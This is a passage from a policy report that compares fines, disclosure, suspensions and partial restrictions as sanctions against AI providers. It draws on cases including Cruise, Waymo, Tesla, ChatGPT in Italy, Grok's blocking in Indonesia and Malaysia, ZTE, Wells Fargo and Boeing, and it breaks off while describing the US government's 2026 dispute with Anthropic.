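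An AI regulator could use similar exceptions. If a model on sale might be dangerous, officials could warn its users about the suspected fault and say plainly that they had not yet decided whether the provider broke the law. If the danger had passed, they would have little reason to go public before reaching a finding.

### Firms that stop reporting

Disclosure can also discourage firms from reporting their own incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident leads to publicity that costs the firm *R*. If the firm hides the incident, the regulator has a probability *q* of discovering it anyway. The firm then suffers the same publicity and an extra penalty *F* for hiding it. A firm that cares only about average cost will report only if *R* is less than *q*(*R* + *F*), which means:

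*F* > *R*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If *q* is 0.2, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than four times the cost of publicity. If publicity would cost the example provider €300 million, the penalty would have to exceed €1.2 billion, the most that a 3% cap allows. Making publicity more costly therefore requires larger fines for hiding incidents or a better chance of detection.

A regulator could make firms less reluctant to report incidents by publishing what went wrong but withholding the names of those that report promptly. Other developers could still learn from the incident, but the firm's customers would not know to react, so the regulator would give up some deterrence in exchange for information. This reluctance mattered less for OSHA because its inspectors could find violations themselves.

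### Customers with nowhere else to go

Even well-informed customers may stay with an unsafe provider if switching is difficult. A business that has built its software around one model would have to test and adapt a replacement, and the replacement might be no safer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, rates the leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In summer 2025, the institute found that none of the major companies was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI, according to Fortune (2025).

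When every supplier gets a poor rating, customers can only choose the least bad one. Companies still have a reason to score better than their rivals, but not to become safe enough. Disclosure would work better if the regulator reported a specific fault that competing models did not have.

### How AI companies responded to exposure

Journalists, campaigners and politicians publicly criticized several AI companies over safety documents in 2025. No regulator had made a finding, but the companies' responses are some evidence of whether bad publicity changes their behavior.

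Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. Google published a card on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April Google added a reference to unnamed external testers, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by the campaign group PauseAI. Publicity may not have caused these changes. Google had already described the card as forthcoming on 2 April, a week before Fortune's article.

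In August a group of UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments and asked it to set a timetable for publishing future safety evaluations, TIME reported. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In April, Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether British or American government evaluators had received the model. The August statement was a direct reply to the lawmakers, so the link with publicity is clear. But Google only revealed more about past testing, and its reply did not include the timetable.

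Elon Musk's company xAI made a larger change after Fortune and others criticised it for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. About five weeks later, xAI (2025) issued a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August, and published its first model card at about the same time. The criticism may have hurried xAI along, but there are other explanations. The company had promised in February to update a draft of the framework within three months, so the new version was already overdue. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models had also begun to apply on 2 August.

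The new documents did not necessarily make the models safer. One critic argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework did very little to reduce risk. Drawing on company documents, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI soon afterwards released a coding model that violated the framework. A company can answer criticism about a missing policy by publishing one, which takes much less effort than following it.

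xAI has continued to publish. A new framework from xAI is dated 31 December 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for malicious use, loss of control and dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. The company that launched Grok 4 without a safety report was therefore publishing one for a new model nine months later. By then, however, publication was no longer only a matter of reputation. The December framework appeared the day before California's AI safety law took effect, and the June 2026 version promises a full "systemic risk assessment" at least once a year, using a term from EU law. The timing fits a response to legal duties at least as well as a response to bad publicity.

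## Suspending permission to deploy

A suspension takes an unsafe product away from all its users, including those who would have kept using it, so it prevents harm directly as well as deterring it. It also gives the firm a reason to fix the fault quickly, because the firm earns nothing from the product until the regulator allows it back. Bad publicity, by contrast, leaves the product on sale while customers, staff and investors decide what they think of it.

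### From finding to return

California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows each step in suspending permission to deploy. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes how it did so.

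1. Legal basis. State rules let the DMV suspend a permit if the cars are unsafe for the public, or if the company has misrepresented safety information.
2. Finding. The DMV relied on both grounds. The second movement suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a person was hurt. At a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the first stop. They learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.
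3. Order. Cruise had to stop all commercial driverless operations on public roads immediately. Police could impound any car that kept running.
4. Loss of revenue. This began the same day. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days of the request, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.
5. Correction. Cruise had to fix the deficiencies that had caused the suspension.
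6. Return. Cruise had to demonstrate the correction to the DMV. There was "no set time for a suspension", according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

A firm can usually contest a fine before paying it, but a suspension costs the firm money before its case is heard. The example provider earns about €11 million a day in profit from its EU sales, so if it waited 26 days for a hearing under California's timetable, it would lose €285 million even if it won. Imposing that loss before a hearing is easier to defend when the product might soon hurt somebody than when the danger has passed.

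Suspension speeds up correction because it has no fixed end date. The example provider saves €11 million if it returns one day sooner, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on engineers and testing to gain the day. A single fine gives no such incentive once the firm has paid it. A fine that grew by €11 million a day would give the same incentive as a suspension, but the model would stay on sale until the firm fixed it.

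The DMV let Cruise keep its separate permit for testing with a safety driver in the car. This matters for the last two steps, because a firm barred from all testing will struggle to prove that it has corrected anything.

### When a suspension costs more than a fine

A turnover-based fine and a suspension can be compared directly. Let *T* be the firm's annual turnover, *c* the cap on the fine as a share of turnover, *s* the share of turnover that comes from the suspended market, and *m* the share of that revenue the firm loses as profit when sales stop. Then:

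- the largest fine is *cT*
- a suspension of *d* days costs *smT* × *d* / 365

The two are equal when

*d* = 365*c* / (*sm*)

For the example provider, *c* is 0.03, *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.5, so the break-even is about 110 days. A shorter suspension costs the firm less than the maximum fine. The result depends heavily on the two shares.

| Share of turnover in the suspended market | Share of that revenue lost as profit | Break-even with a 3% cap |
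|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 44 days |
| 20% | 80% | 68 days |
| 20% | 50% | 110 days |
| 20% | 25% | 219 days |
| 5% | 50% | 438 days |

Suspension gives small countries little leverage. If a country provides 1% of a firm's turnover, a suspension there would have to last six years to cost the firm as much as a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. For that country's government, a fine is the stronger threat, provided that it can collect it.

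The break-even is 110 days for a firm of any size with the same shares, because the fine and the lost profit are both proportional to turnover. The idea that suspension deters very large firms better than fines do is therefore mostly an argument against fixed fines. A suspension would cost the example provider more than a fixed fine of €15 million after a day and a half. For a firm a thousandth of its size, which would lose €4 million in a full year of suspension, it would take almost four years.

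Three other things can change the comparison, one of which is customers leaving and not coming back. If a tenth of the example provider's EU business goes to rivals during the suspension and stays away for two years, the firm loses another €800 million, and the break-even falls from 110 days to about 37.

Suspension also has the advantage of speed. At the 10% return assumed earlier, a €1.2 billion fine paid three years after the launch costs the firm the equivalent of about €900 million at the start. An immediate suspension would cost the firm that much after only 82 days.

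Suspensions may deter less than fines if managers think they are less likely. Officials may well hesitate to suspend a product that millions of people use, especially when hospitals or government offices depend on it. If managers see a 30% chance of the maximum fine but only a 10% chance of a suspension, the suspension has to last about 11 months to deter equally, three times as long as if the two penalties were equally likely.

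The formula also assumes that the firm makes money. Since 2016 Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. For a business like that, *m* can be zero or negative, because every day off the road saves cash. But the firm still loses time against its competitors and the confidence of its funders. An AI start-up that subsidises its users is in the same position, and no formula based on current profit will measure what it loses from a suspension.

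### Cruise and Pony.ai

Cruise's fines were small by comparison. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, or $112,500 in all (Claims Journal, 2024). The federal road safety agency added $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Cruise also admitted giving that agency a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The three fines total about $2.1 million, while Cruise's owner had been absorbing losses of more than $1 billion a year on average.

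After the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of them. Its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It never regained permission to run without a human driver in California. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

It is unclear whether the suspension caused Cruise to close. GM (2024) instead cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand. Ford had closed its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier without any comparable suspension, because it did not expect to profit for years. Cruise may have been heading the same way. We can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the losses, because there is no similar company that had the same crash and kept its permit. The misleading account of the crash also makes it hard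 to know how the DMV would have treated an honest company with the same fault.

The case of Pony.ai, another self-driving company, shows that a firm can fix a fault long before the regulator restores its permit. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew its permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare rounding error that had made the driving software shut itself off. They accepted that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately and did not need to take its three affected cars off the road permanently. Yet the DMV did not let the company return until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

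### Waymo and partial restrictions

Until April 2026, the DMV had almost no options between talking to a company and fully suspending its permission to deploy. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, officials thought a suspension was too drastic and negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The crash happened two months later. The rules at the time were close to the broken pyramid that Scott describes, and the DMV had to rely on the company's consent.

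Under new rules, the California DMV can limit a company's fleet, operating area, hours, road types and weather conditions, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the fault. Police can also give a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, although the California State Assembly paper notes that the notice carries no set penalty. California's sanctions now range from notices and partial restrictions to suspension and revocation, but none of them includes a fine.

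The November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo, an early use of these powers, took effect six days after the first of the two incidents that prompted it. Waymo has to produce evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV gave no date for a decision. Waymo can collect that evidence because it may still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, as Potter notes.

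Waymo's earlier correction had not lasted. After its cars drove into construction zones in May, the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it updated its software. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return. About three months later, they were driving into closed construction zones again. A firm that loses money each day its service is paused has a reason to fix the fault, but also a reason to conclude too soon that it has. The regulator therefore has to test the correction itself or have somebody independent test it, because a quick return is little evidence that the fault is fixed.

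The ban incapacitates Waymo's driverless cars in one setting, California's freeways, but it is less clear whether the ban deters the company. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states, where the DMV has no authority, but it had done the same in May and might have done so again without an order. No other robotaxi company of its size had the same incidents without being restricted, so there is no company to compare it with.

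### Tesla's licences

California threatened to suspend Tesla's licences over its marketing rather than how its cars had driven, but the suspension did not take effect. From May 2021 Tesla advertised its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though a car with these features cannot drive itself. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against the company's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

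In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which would have stopped production, and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. California is Tesla's largest US market (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). By 17 February 2026 Tesla had dropped the word from its California marketing, and the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that the company would keep its licences.

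This looks like an example of the pyramid, because the regulator held back a severe sanction and got what it wanted without closing any showrooms. But the case took just over two years to go from accusation to decision, compared with three weeks for Cruise. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that the DMV often needs an administrative law judge's approval to discipline a licence holder, after both sides submit evidence and filings. Cruise's permits came under rules that allowed immediate action against an unreasonable risk.

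Tesla had also changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations and well before the judge proposed a suspension, which suggests that the proceedings themselves had some effect. But changing a name costs far less than redesigning a car, so the case does not show that the threat of a 30-day suspension would make a company carry out an expensive safety fix. Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

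### Countries that blocked chatbots

At the end of March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI's executives met the authority on 5 April, and in letters over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the restriction. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI adopted certain measures by the end of the month. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023).

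OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and shown it to people before they registered. It also let European users keep their conversations out of its training data and gave people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased, according to a list in Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. These were real changes, but mostly notices and forms, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model.

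The regulator had much less success with the fine in the same case. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the restriction. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court decided the appeal on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The restriction changed the product within a month, whereas three years of investigation and litigation over the fine have so far left OpenAI with nothing to pay.

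Lost revenue is a poor explanation for OpenAI's speed. A firm like the example provider would lose about €31 million if it spent four weeks without a country that supplied 2% of its turnover, and ChatGPT in early 2023 earned far less. OpenAI may have feared that other European authorities would copy Italy, or it may have found the changes cheap enough to make anyway. No country made the same demands backed only by a fine, so nobody can say how much the block contributed to OpenAI's speed.

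In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within days xAI's social network X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Both countries restored access on conditions, Malaysia after about two weeks and Indonesia after about three. But regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating, and advertisers and app stores were under pressure too. These pressures may have influenced X's decision more than the blocks did, because the two countries provide a small share of xAI's revenue.

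| Case | From trigger to decision | From decision to return or correction | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days after the crash | Never returned to driverless service in California | Recall of 950 cars; new leadership; later closure |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | 6 days after the first November incident | No date set | Freeway rides stopped in every market |
| Tesla, 2025 | About 25 months after the accusation | About 2 months, with no suspension | "Autopilot" dropped from California marketing |
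| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days after the data breach | About 4 weeks | Privacy notices, opt-outs and erasure |
| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | Within weeks of the images spreading | About 2 and 3 weeks | Limits on editing pictures of real people |

The firms resumed deployment fastest when the fix was simple, such as adding a notice or a filter. When the regulator wanted proof that a vehicle would drive safely, the process took far longer or had no end date. For most of an AI model's dangerous abilities, the process would probably also be slow, because a provider can add a filter in a week but may need months to show that users cannot get around it.

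### Licences for frontier AI

Each of these regulators used a legal power it already had. The DMV controlled permits and dealer licences, and Italy could stop the use of personal data. Most AI models need no permission to go on sale, so a regulator that wants one withdrawn must find a power written for that purpose, as in the EU, or use one from another field of law. A power from another field may not address the danger. Privacy law let Italy act against ChatGPT's handling of data, but it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that can design a pathogen.

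Some people have proposed licences for the most capable models, often called frontier models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of ability and be able to take those licences away. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, but neither plan became law.

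A licensing requirement would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the provider. The provider would have to show that a model is safe enough before selling it, whereas without licensing the regulator must show that the model is dangerous before it can act. Suspending a licence would only put the provider back in the position of having to show that the model is safe enough. Opponents object that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones cannot, so licensing would protect the firms it was supposed to restrain. The regulator would also have to define which models need a licence, and a threshold based on computing power could miss a small model specialised in something dangerous.

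AI licences could be staged like California's robotaxi permits. A robotaxi company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry the public. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, together with a structured argument that the system is safe, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An AI licence could begin with a few hundred vetted users, then extend to general access, and finally to agents that act unsupervised. A regulator could then move a provider back one or more stages while leaving the earlier ones open. The DMV did this with Cruise, which lost both its driverless permits but could still test with a safety driver.

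It is hard to find a countable measure of whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Miles driven are a rough measure of driving experience, but they did not settle whether Waymo's cars were safe. The cars had driven 61.5 million miles by late 2025 and still entered closed construction zones the following year. A billion harmless answers from a chatbot reveal even less about how it would respond to the one user who wants to attack a power grid.

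### Released weights, internal testing and borders

Cruise could recall 950 cars because it still controlled them. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, change it and pass it on. A regulator can order the developer to take down the files and stop hosting the model, which may slow its spread, but existing copies will keep working. The order also does little to deter developers, because one that gives the weights away may earn little from them directly. In that case, *m* in the break-even formula is close to zero, and no length of suspension matches the fine. For these models, a suspension can incapacitate the developer only if it comes before release.

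Suspending sales also does nothing about harm from models that the developer tests or uses internally. A model with no customers can break into another company's network during a test, or help its developer's staff build a more dangerous successor. Closing the public service may even free computing power for internal work. Robotaxi law avoids this gap by requiring permits for testing as well as deployment, and the Waymo order covers both. An equivalent for AI would need to cover models in training and internal use, where officials would find it much harder to check compliance than with a robotaxi, which a traffic officer can see on a closed road.

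National borders also weaken the sanction. People in a country that blocks a chatbot can often reach it through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. If they keep paying, the firm keeps part of its revenue. If 30% of the example provider's EU business continued this way, the break-even would rise from 110 to 156 days. People who do not get round the block may switch to a worse model from a provider that no regulator is watching.

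A national block on a model protects residents from the risks of using it themselves better than it protects them from people who use it abroad. Italy could stop ChatGPT from collecting Italian users' data. But if a model helped criminals break into hospital computers, blocking it in Italy would not protect an Italian hospital from an attacker in a country where the model was still available. No single government can block a model everywhere attackers are, unless the provider responds by suspending it everywhere, as Waymo did with its freeway rides.

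## Sanctions for firms too important to shut down

The more hospitals and government offices depend on a provider's model, the harder it is for a regulator to suspend it. The provider knows this, so it has less reason to fear a suspension.

### When a firm believes the threat

Let *H* be the harm that a suspension would prevent and *D* the disruption it would cause. A regulator that weighs only these two will suspend the product only if

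*H* > *D*

Suppose officials estimate that the example provider's model has a 2% chance each month of enabling a cyberattack that would cost Europe €10 billion. *H* would then be €200 million a month. If most customers could switch to another model within days, *D* might be €50 million, and suspension would make sense. If hospitals and government agencies have built their work around the model, *D* might be €500 million, and suspension would do more harm than good.

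The provider can make the same estimate. A month without EU sales would cost it about €333 million in profit, but if it puts the chance of that at 2%, its expected loss is less than €7 million. It also has a reason to keep *D* high, for instance by offering hospitals cheap contracts or making it hard for them to switch to a rival.

A regulator can lower *D* in advance. US regulators require the largest banks to file "living wills", plans for how the bank could fail without causing others to fail. An AI regulator could similarly require hospitals to keep a second supplier ready for essential work, at their own expense. A regulator might also accept a loss in one case so that other providers take its threats seriously. But officials get the blame for the disruption immediately, while the benefit comes later and is hard to see.

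Regulators sometimes act against a firm even when many others depend on it. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for nearly two years, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. They did this although many airlines relied on the plane. The crashes had already made the harm clear, whereas an AI regulator would often have only a forecast of harm.

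A partial restriction can meet the condition when a full suspension does not. Suppose most of the cyberattack risk comes from the model's ability to run hacking tools on outside networks. Switching off that ability might remove €160 million of the expected monthly harm and cause only €20 million of disruption. If the restriction would cost the provider €40 million a month and the provider thinks it is 50% likely, its expected loss is €20 million. That is about three times its expected loss from a full suspension, which it thinks is very unlikely.

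### ZTE and the fear of corporate collapse

The US ban on ZTE in 2018 shows how quickly a government can retreat after threatening a firm's survival. ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had illegally sold American technology to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million under a settlement in March 2017, and the Commerce Department suspended an order that would have cut the company off from American suppliers. ZTE then made false statements to the department, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018). It had also paid bonuses to staff involved in the violations.

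The department activated the order on 15 April 2018. American companies could no longer sell ZTE even off-the-shelf components, which threatened to put it out of business, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). In May ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. Within days President Trump complained of "too many jobs in China lost" and said he had instructed the department to fix the problem, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

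In June the two sides agreed new terms that required ZTE to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow (an account held by a third party) and replace its board and senior managers. For ten years it also had to employ a compliance team that the department would choose and direct. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) announced the end of the ban in July, about three months after it began.

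The ban led to changes in ZTE's management that $892 million in penalties had not produced. But it also showed other firms that a president might step in when a sanction threatened to destroy a large company, especially during trade talks with its home country. The settlement allowed the government to impose a new ban during the next ten years, but ZTE had reason to doubt that it would. The threat to take the escrow money was more believable, because taking it would disrupt only ZTE.

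American prosecutors have worried about destroying companies since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. Clients had already begun to leave, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Andersen stopped that work within months, and most of its 85,000 staff had to find other employers. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

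In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle money-laundering charges without a conviction. The following year the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, or "too big to jail", as critics put it.

The fear of collapse seems exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies, which would make convictions look safer than they are. But in 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions, paid almost $9 billion and stayed in business. New York's financial regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing certain dollar payments for a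 year.

Markoff's finding applies less well to a suspension. Most convicted companies can keep selling their products, whereas ZTE could not make its products without American parts. An AI start-up with one model and large debts might not survive a long suspension either. A partial restriction lets the regulator act against such firms without having to guess whether they would survive a suspension.

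### The cap on Wells Fargo's assets

Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was about $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Particle.news' *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. The bank could still take deposits and lend as long as its total assets stayed below the cap. It also had to replace four directors that year.

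The cap had no end date. To have it removed, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025). This took more than seven years, until 3 June 2025. The rest of the order remained until March 2026, when the bank had shown that the improvements were effective and completed a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that the work had taken "nearly a decade".

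The cap's cost to Wells Fargo depends on how fast the bank would otherwise have grown. If its assets had grown by 4% a year, they would have averaged about $310 billion more over the period. At a profit of 1% a year on those assets, the cap cost the bank about $23 billion. At 2% growth, it cost about $11 billion. Both estimates may be too high, because a bank that cannot grow will drop its least profitable business first. When the cap ended, Wells Fargo gave each of its 215,000 full-time employees $2,000, or $430 million in all, which suggests how much its managers valued the end of the cap.

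Fines continued while the cap was in place. Wells Fargo agreed to pay $1 billion in April 2018 over car insurance and mortgage fees, $3 billion in 2020 over the false accounts, and $3.7 billion in 2022, of which $2 billion was compensation for customers. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists other payments, including a $385 million insurance settlement and a $35 million fine over investment advice. Each payment settled particular violations, but the bank could not pay to remove the cap, so its managers had to convince the Federal Reserve that they had repaired the bank's controls.

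Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the repair to management, board oversight and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Barr had helped supervise the bank, so his judgement is not independent. The bank also changed its chief executive twice in those years, and nobody can know how it would have behaved without the cap. Seven years is a long time for a sanction meant to encourage quick correction. The cap cost the bank about $3 billion a year, against annual profits of around $20 billion, which hurt it but did not make the repair urgent.

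The cap on Wells Fargo's assets disrupted customers far less than closing the bank would have, but it could still restrict needed lending. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An exception for a sudden public need is easier to add to a cap than to a full suspension.

### The limit on Boeing's production

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Four bolts were missing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, capped Boeing's production of 737 MAX jets at 38 a month. Shepardson and Catchpole call the cap unprecedented and note that Boeing was deep in debt and losing money. A planemaker receives most of the price when it delivers an aircraft, so a limit on production also limits its income.

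In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation, to settle a criminal charge over the two 737 MAX crashes. That did not prevent the later fault with the missing bolts, which accident investigators blamed on Boeing's inadequate training and oversight. The FAA sought a further $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. That sum equals about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

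Boeing and the FAA agreed on measures to judge whether the factory was ready to build faster. These included employees' proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent redoing work and tasks left unfinished when a plane moved down the line. The FAA also inspected the production lines before raising the cap to 42 planes a month in October 2025, Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. In May 2026 Boeing passed another review and began moving towards 47, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

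The evidence on quality is encouraging, though much of it comes from Boeing itself. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of the FAA's 89 checks on 737 MAX production. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety inspections of its own aircraft, which suggests that the regulator saw progress. By May 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was describing all the agreed measures as "very positive".

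The cap may deserve only part of the credit. Boeing made far fewer than 38 jets a month in 2024, partly because a strike stopped its factories for almost eight weeks, and did not reach the limit until the second quarter of 2025. The cap therefore did not hold back production for more than a year. It could still have influenced Boeing's plans, because managers knew they would need the FAA's approval to exceed it. Boeing also replaced its chief executive and other senior managers after the accident.

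The production limit dealt with a likely cause of the fault, since a factory working too fast leaves tasks unfinished and has less time to check its work. The cap on Wells Fargo's assets was less direct, because a bank can open false accounts without growing. In both cases, though, the regulator required the firm to show that it had improved before it could expand, which the earlier fines had not done.

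### Partial restrictions for AI

An AI regulator could limit new releases, new customers, a single capability or autonomous use. Each restriction needs a different check and hurts different people.

| Restriction | How to verify it | Who would be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| No new model releases | Compare the model in service with a registered version | Customers waiting for improvements |
| No new customers | Audit accounts and try to sign up through resellers | Businesses that need the model but have no account |
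| One capability disabled | Have independent testers try to restore it | People with a legitimate use for it |
| Limits on autonomous use | Inspect logs and give agents test tasks | Businesses that leave agents to work unattended |

A ban on new releases is closest to Boeing's production limit. It suits a provider that has been launching models before finishing its safety tests, because it gives staff time to finish them. A public launch is easy to notice, but a provider could replace a model without changing its name. To detect this, the regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and have inspectors compare it with the model on the provider's servers. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The ban would need an exception for security fixes. Like a suspension of sales, it would not cover internal use.

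A ban on new customers suits a provider that has grown faster than its ability to detect misuse. Existing customers, including hospitals, would keep their service. But they could use the model much more, and some could resell access. A cap on total use, measured in computing power or the amount of text processed, would limit both. The Federal Reserve took a similar approach when it capped Wells Fargo's assets rather than its number of customers. Neither a ban on new customers nor a cap on total use would stop criminals who already have accounts from misusing the model.

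Disabling one capability causes the least disruption when the danger is specific, such as help with writing computer viruses. It is also the hardest restriction to verify, because even if testers can't get the model to write a virus, someone more skilled might. The restriction may do the most harm to people defending against the same danger, such as a hospital security team that might use the model to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

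Limits on autonomous use keep a product in service but stop it from acting alone where it has proved unsafe, like California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways. A provider might have to make its agents stop for human approval before spending money or changing anything on an outside system. The regulator could check this by running test tasks on the provider's own service. Use by business customers is harder to check, because their software can send a model a series of short requests and act on the answers without any human involved. Requiring approval also achieves little if a tired employee approves everything.

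Such restrictions will usually cost the provider much less per day than a suspension. By the break-even formula, a restriction that removed a tenth of the example provider's EU profit would take about three years to cost as much as the maximum fine. A regulator that also wants strong deterrence could add a fine, as American regulators did with Wells Fargo, or tighten the restriction at set dates if the provider misses its targets. It could also relax the restriction in steps, as the FAA did when it raised Boeing's limit, so that relaxing it by mistake does not expose everybody at once.

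### The designation of Anthropic

A regulator needs discretion to fit a restriction to a fault, and officials can use it against firms they dislike. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 is a test case for this danger, although the dispute was over a contract rather than an unsafe deployment.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to remove the limits in its terms on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without the limits. He was threatening both to treat Claude as a danger and to treat it as something the country could not do without.

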